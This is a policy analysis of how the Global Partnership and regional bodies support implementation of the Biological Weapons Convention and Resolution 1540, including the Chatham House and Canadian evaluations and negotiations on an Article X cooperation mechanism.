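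Regional organizations can fill part of the gap. With European Union support, the counter-terrorism committee of the Organization of American States (OAS) ran a project called "Strengthening Biosafety and Biosecurity in Latin America in line with Resolution 1540". According to the Global Partnership, the project aimed to build a stronger safety culture in laboratories, create a regional network of experts and raise standards. In October 2023, the OAS committee and the University of Maryland released research publications on biological threats in the region.

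In January 2023, for example, the Partnership reported that the OAS and the EU were working with Uruguay to establish a national authority for the BWC. An authority is an institution, rather than the single official who may serve as a contact point. With a proper legal mandate, it could demand information from other ministries, which many contact points cannot do. It could also oversee the biological controls that Resolution 1540 requires, where the resolution overlaps with the BWC. How much Uruguay's laboratories benefit will depend on the authority's powers, staff and budget.

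A regional project avoids much of the matching problem. The EU approves one budget, and the OAS can then work with several countries without finding a donor for each. But the donor and the organization choose the subject in advance, so a country that mainly needs help with its ports gets little from a project on laboratories.

The EU has other ways to fund work on the resolution, including contributions to UNODA's trust fund and a programme on export controls. Since 2010 it has also had a network called the "Centres of Excellence", with regional offices, to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In the 2016 issue of the Center for International Trade & Security's journal, Maurizio Martellini proposed using these offices for pilot projects on Resolution 1540 in a few countries that wanted help. Partnership members would supply the expertise.

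### Coordination since 2024

Progress on the Committee's own procedure has been slow. When the Security Council extended the Committee's mandate in November 2022, it told the Committee to review its matching mechanism. In the spring of 2024, the Stimson Center's *UNSCR 1540 at 20 Years* (2024) expressed "little hope even for more modest tweaks". The Committee nevertheless approved an update in November 2024, which its chair said was meant to help it share requests, process replies and deliver help faster. In October 2025 it also held an open meeting where providers could present their offers. Five new requests in the following year are too few to show whether the update works.

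The Committee has also had trouble running itself. It had no chair in 2025 until June, when members elected Panama's ambassador. Laura Navalta, the British mission's expert, writes in UNODA's *1540er* (2026) that six drafts of the 2025 work programme failed. In March 2026 the Committee again had no chair, so the United States, which held the Council's presidency that month, gave the annual briefing. The Group of Experts also had vacancies. The 2026 programme, however, passed after a single draft. Under it, the Committee will discuss findings on assistance every six months.

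The next full review of the resolution is due in 2027. The last one, in 2022, put implementation at 56 per cent worldwide, about six per cent more than in 2016. As the Stimson Center explains, this figure is the share of boxes filled in on the forms that record each country's measures. A country can raise it by passing a law that nobody enforces, so a higher figure in 2027 would be weak evidence that the help was good.

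The 1540 Support Unit within UNODA does much of the daily coordination. Voluntary contributions help fund its work through the Trust Fund for Global and Regional Disarmament Activities. Besides the donors already mentioned, UNODA lists Andorra, Kazakhstan, South Korea, New Zealand and the Carnegie Corporation, a private foundation.

Two Partnership members, the United States and Germany, have in turn supported Costa Rica's work on its action plan. The OAS organized the first workshop in August 2025 with a US export-control programme. UNODA ran the second in April 2026 with German funding, and more than 40 people from nearly 20 ministries and other institutions attended. Costa Rica's contact point hoped to finish the plan in 2026.

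The Partnership changed its own approach in November 2025, when it adopted deliverables for threats that cut across the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear fields. The Global Partnership's *CBRN Security* lists three:

- stronger controls on trade and exports
- action against disinformation about these weapons and materials
- work on the benefits and risks of technologies relevant to weapons of mass destruction

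The Partnership wants these aims to give its work more continuity between presidencies, which has been a weakness. It also presents them as support for Resolution 1540. They match the resolution most closely on trade controls, which it requires. The second aim grew out of a Canadian-funded pilot that first dealt with disinformation about Russia's war against Ukraine, according to the Global Partnership's *Countering WMD Disinformation Initiative*. Countering disinformation may be worthwhile, but the resolution does not call on states to do it. The Global Partnership's *Principles and Guidelines* mention artificial intelligence as a possible tool for reducing threats.

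UNODA's Support Unit has brought its own proposals to the Partnership. At the November 2025 meeting in Vancouver, it asked for support to keep its coordinator for Asia and the Pacific and to develop an AI tool that would help officials identify controlled goods. In Paris in February 2026, it proposed a training project for small island states. In June 2026 the unit was still inviting members to contribute to all three.

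## What the Partnership reports and what an evaluation found

Partnership members run their projects separately, but since 2017 they have also spoken as a group at BWC meetings. In their joint papers, they report spending more than US$1.6 billion on biology in the six years to 2022, but they give much less information about what the money achieved. In 2025 and 2026, outside evaluators examined the Partnership as a whole for the first time. They judged it valuable but too dependent on a few members, and did not try to measure the results of most of its projects.

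### Joint statements and the argument over Article X

BWC members hold a review conference about every five years, and the one in November 2016 ended without a new programme of work. In *Strengthening the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (2017), all 31 members of the Global Partnership urged other states to agree in December 2017 on a programme that included expert meetings on set topics. They also announced a separate paper listing the projects relevant to Article X that they had funded or carried out in the past year.

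Lists like this are a response to an old complaint that rich countries neglect their side of the treaty's bargain. *BWC Article X* (Shearer, Vahey and colleagues, 2025) describes three versions of it. Some states say there is too little cooperation, and some say donors do not meet their requests, especially for new biotechnology. Others, often led by Cuba, Iran and Venezuela, object to export controls and sanctions, which they say keep out medical and scientific supplies in breach of Article X. The accused governments reply that they cooperate a great deal and do not block legitimate trade.

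A long list of projects is good evidence against the claim that there is too little cooperation. But it doesn't show whether donors met the requests they received, because it records only what they chose to fund. It also doesn't help a Cuban laboratory that cannot import a machine because of sanctions.

Still, the Partnership reports more than most BWC members do. In 2011, BWC members encouraged one another to report on their Article X work every two years. Apart from the Partnership's own reports, Shearer and colleagues found only 39 such reports, from 12 states and the European Union.

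In April 2022 the Global Partnership told the committee preparing the next review conference about 55 projects from the previous year. That October its members met in Berlin under Germany's presidency and issued a declaration on biological security. *Global Partnership States Commit to Biosecurity Actions* (Davenport, 2022) reports that the members called for a group of experts to "identify concrete steps" to strengthen the BWC, and for a regular review of relevant science.

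The Ninth Review Conference largely met both requests that December. It created the working group that is now trying to strengthen the treaty, and it decided to develop mechanisms for reviewing scientific developments and for cooperation under Article X. Non-aligned states had pressed for the cooperation mechanism since the 1990s. The Partnership deserves only part of the credit, because the decisions needed the consent of states with quite different priorities.

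At the same conference, the Partnership submitted a compendium of 311 projects, its largest. Japan, Canada and Germany repeated the total in their 2023 working paper, which offered the Partnership's experience to the new working group. They argued that Article X cooperation reduces the danger from natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents as well as from attacks. This is a sensible argument to make to countries that worry more about diseases such as cholera than about bioterrorism. But the three governments promised no new money and did not discuss sanctions or export controls.

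### What the totals count

| Period | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to 2022 | 311 projects worth over US$1.6 billion (€1.54 billion) | Article X projects that 20 members funded or carried out |
| 2021 | 55 projects worth over €237 million | Article X projects that members funded or carried out |
| 2025 | 344 projects in 158 countries | Nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological projects, more than 100 of them biological |

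The average project in the 2022 compendium was worth about US$5.1 million. Treaty work tends to cost less. Canada's latest grant to UNODA, for example, is below that average, though it covers three years of BWC work in three regions. Laboratories, equipment and disease surveillance probably account for much more of the US$1.6 billion than legal advice or help with forms.

Spending on laboratories and surveillance is a poor indicator of treaty membership, laws or CBMs, because different people handle them. A health ministry can run an excellent donor-funded laboratory while a bill on biological weapons sits in the justice ministry and nobody in the foreign ministry has time to prepare the CBM report. A new high-containment laboratory gives the country more to declare in that report, but doesn't ensure that anyone files it. A country can also join the BWC after a few workshops and visits, as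 Comoros did, without a donor building anything.

The totals also don't show who does the work. The 20 contributors to the 2022 compendium included Jordan and Mexico but not Australia, South Korea or Poland. Some of the other members that did not contribute, such as Ukraine and Georgia, have received biological assistance themselves.

Davenport reports more than 100 biological projects for 2025, against 55 in 2021. The 2021 figure covers only projects that members considered relevant to Article X, so the difference does not necessarily show rapid growth. Projects that last several years may also appear in each year's count, so adding the annual totals could count the same work more than once.

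### Russia's charges about laboratories in Ukraine

In 2022, the year of its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia alleged that Ukrainian public health laboratories with American support were violating Article I of the BWC. It had made similar allegations about Georgia. Shearer and colleagues note that Russia called for consultations under Article V, which a member had done only once before, and made the first complaint to the Security Council under Article VI.

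*Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* (Littlewood and Lentzos, 2024) records that the Council rejected Russia's case. At the BWC consultations, Australia, Canada, Norway, South Korea and several other members argued that the laboratory work was a prime example of Article X cooperation. They warned that such allegations could deter governments from accepting help. Ukraine and the United States called the charges disinformation in support of the invasion and said their projects had been public for years.

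The Partnership replied similarly in Berlin, where its members condemned Russian "disinformation activities" that discredited peaceful cooperation, including their own. Susanne Baumann, a senior official at the German foreign ministry, accused Russia of a "desperate and futile attempt to justify its war of aggression".

The projects' long public record is a better reason to disbelieve Russia's charges than the Council's decision, since governments rarely spend years publishing details of a secret weapons programme. The decision was a political one that governments made without an inspectors' report, so it does not by itself show that the charges were false.

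Listing a laboratory project in the compendia also makes it harder for Russia to present the project as a secret, because the donor has already told BWC members about it. But a short entry can't prove what happens inside the laboratory, and it won't persuade a government that already distrusts the donor.

CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) records that in August 2026 Russia was still pressing its proposal for CBMs on military laboratories abroad. At the same session, Canada and the Partnership's counter-disinformation initiative held an event on disinformation as a threat to the BWC. UNODA lists the Canadian official Trevor Smith among the speakers.

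### The Chatham House evaluation

The Partnership engaged Chatham House, a research institute in London, for its first independent evaluation. Two of the members being evaluated funded the work, Canada through its Weapons Threat Reduction Program and Britain through its International Biological Security Programme, according to Chatham House's *Evaluation of the Global Partnership*.

The evaluation focused on how the Partnership works, including how members share information, set priorities, start projects and report results. Members have carried out thousands of projects since 2002, far too many to assess in depth. Instead, according to the Global Partnership's summary, the evaluation included a "high-level review" of 13 projects or groups of projects, which the Partnership considers a representative sample.

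The final report, dated February 2026, was favourable overall. Chatham House concluded that the Partnership had played a "decisive role" in reducing the risks it was founded to address, and that no other international body was better placed to coordinate such work. It warned that there would be a dangerous gap without the Partnership. It also praised the Partnership's link with the G7, its informality, its ability to bring different organizations together and its commitment to practical projects lasting several years.

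But Chatham House also found that the Partnership was not having as much impact as it could:

- **Uneven engagement.** The Partnership is a high priority for some members but not for others, as their activity and attendance show.
- **Weak continuity.** Too little carries over from one presidency to the next.
- **No common cause.** Members do not agree on one dominant problem to rally around.
- **A Western image.** Outsiders see the Partnership as a Western body.
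- **Dependence on a few.** Funding and leadership are concentrated, many members are passive, and much depends on individual champions.

These criticisms seem better supported than the finding of a "decisive role". Evaluators who study meetings and procedures can see fairly directly who attends and who pays. To show that the Partnership decisively reduced the risk of an attack, they would need some idea of what would have happened without it, and a quick review of 13 projects can't provide much evidence of that. Nobody can count the attacks that training courses prevented, so the claim is easiest to believe for the early work in Russia, where evaluators can at least count the weapons destroyed.

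Several of these weaknesses matter particularly for the BWC and Resolution 1540. Britain made the resolution a priority during its 2013 presidency, but each presidency lasts only a year. The Partnership's Western image is a handicap in BWC negotiations because donors need the trust of non-aligned states, and Russia tells those states that Western-funded laboratories are a threat. Attendance was already patchy in 2023, when at most 24 of the 30 member countries took part in the Tokyo meeting, according to figures in the working paper by Japan, Canada and Germany.

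Chatham House made 17 recommendations on the Partnership's policy, membership and participation, profile, and operations. Those on membership and participation most directly address the problems of image and passive members. The Partnership's members have promised to respond to each recommendation and prepare a collective reply.

France made this follow-up a "cornerstone" of its presidency's work on governance. In its welcome statement, published by the Global Partnership (2026), it also promised to approach possible new members and publicize the Partnership's achievements. New members from Africa or Southeast Asia could make the group look less Western, but they would reduce its dependence on a few funders only if some of them could pay for projects. Expansion could also add more passive members. France's presidency ends with the year, so some of the follow-up will probably fall to its successor,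 and Chatham House found this kind of handover weak.

### Canada's evaluation of its own programme

Canada, a member of the Partnership, commissioned the consulting firm Goss Gilroy to evaluate its projects. For the *Evaluation of the Weapons Threat Reduction Program (WTRP), 2018-19 to 2023-24* (2025), prepared for Global Affairs Canada, the consultants examined up to ten projects in each of four fields. They held 84 interviews about these projects, plus 19 with officials and outside experts. They used "contribution analysis", which assesses whether the programme's activities were likely to have helped produce an outcome. They did not compare countries that received help with similar countries that did not.

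The evidence was strong for the most immediate results, such as better skills and knowledge among the people trained. The consultants concluded that Canada was achieving its aims on treaty membership, compliance and enforcement "to some extent", but found it harder to confirm that its projects were the cause. Many older projects were never required to report on outcomes, and most newer ones had not run long enough to show any. The consultants therefore relied heavily on interviews, and spoke to the intended beneficiaries of only a few projects.

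Over six years, Canada spent 13 million Canadian dollars on 16 projects in its Resolution 1540 portfolio, compared with 237 million on 114 biological projects. The gap exists partly because emergency money for COVID-19 went through the biological portfolio. Some biological projects also help countries meet the resolution's requirements, though they are not budgeted under 1540. But Canada was also losing interest in a separate 1540 portfolio, and in 2024 it redirected the portfolio to problems common to all types of weapon. Because of this change, the consultants did no case study of the 1540 projects, so their findings provide little evidence of whether those projects worked.

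The Canadian evaluation supports Chatham House's worry about dependence on a few members. Canada has acted as the Partnership's "informal secretariat", running its website, its communications and the process that matches donors with projects. Organizations that submit proposals told the consultants that the matching process was a good idea in theory. In practice, the money came mainly from Canada, the United States and Britain. This discouraged organizations from applying because they did not expect to reach new funders.

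Matchmaking does work for Canada, whose government said in its response to the evaluation that it finds a "sizable proportion" of its projects through the Partnership. It was less hopeful about a recommendation that the organizations it funds share more of their lessons, because they may not want to help their competitors. Such reluctance would make it harder to learn which kinds of project work.

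### The proposed mechanism for Article X cooperation

Each Partnership member now decides which biological projects to fund. The mechanism that BWC members have been negotiating since 2023 would give recipients more say. Canada and the Philippines, both Partnership members, wrote the proposal that shaped the talks. According to Shearer and colleagues, it provides for a steering group of 20 states to manage the programme and a voluntary trust fund. All BWC members could raise concerns in a larger advisory group.

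A country would send in a request setting out its aims, expected results, timetable and resource needs. Littlewood and Lentzos add that most applicants would pay 15 per cent of the cost themselves, or $30,000 for a $200,000 training programme. The ISU would get more staff to support the work. Iran and other non-aligned states had wanted a stronger body, and proposals in the 1990s would have let it assess whether states were meeting their Article X duties. Since then, agreement has mostly been on a body that only helps to arrange cooperation.

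By the end of the August 2026 session, delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 per cent of the working group's draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). But every agreed paragraph is provisional until members accept the whole report, and some of the hardest questions are still open.

Delegates disagreed about who may pay into the trust fund. The United States objected to contributions from anyone other than BWC member states, which would exclude the European Union. Every other delegation that spoke on this in the plenary debate on 18 August wanted a wider pool of donors. The Netherlands said it was unlikely to contribute on its own if the EU could not. Delegates also disagreed about the role of donors in the steering group. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes controls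 on transfers as still "deeply contested".

The working group has only its December session left, and it decides by consensus, so a single delegation can block the report. Even if the group agrees on a report, the 2027 review conference still has to decide what to do with the recommendations. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic in August but warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

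The biggest change for the Partnership would be a common fund that donors do not control alone. Recipients could then set more of the priorities, which might make the Partnership seem less Western. But contributions would be voluntary, and donors that prefer to choose their own projects could continue to do so. If they did, the fund would stay small and would probably depend on the same few governments that pay for most of the work now. Excluding the EU would make this worse, since it is one of the main donors to BWC work.

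Requests might also be less vague than many of those sent to the 1540 Committee, because the new mechanism would ask for details from the start. Some countries would need help to provide those details, and Partnership members could pay for that help.

The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) would make national contact points responsible for telling the ISU and other members what kinds of help their countries need most. This would make the training of contact points in Africa more useful. The draft would also have countries report the assistance projects they take part in when they file their CBMs, so BWC members could compare donors' lists of projects with what recipients report.
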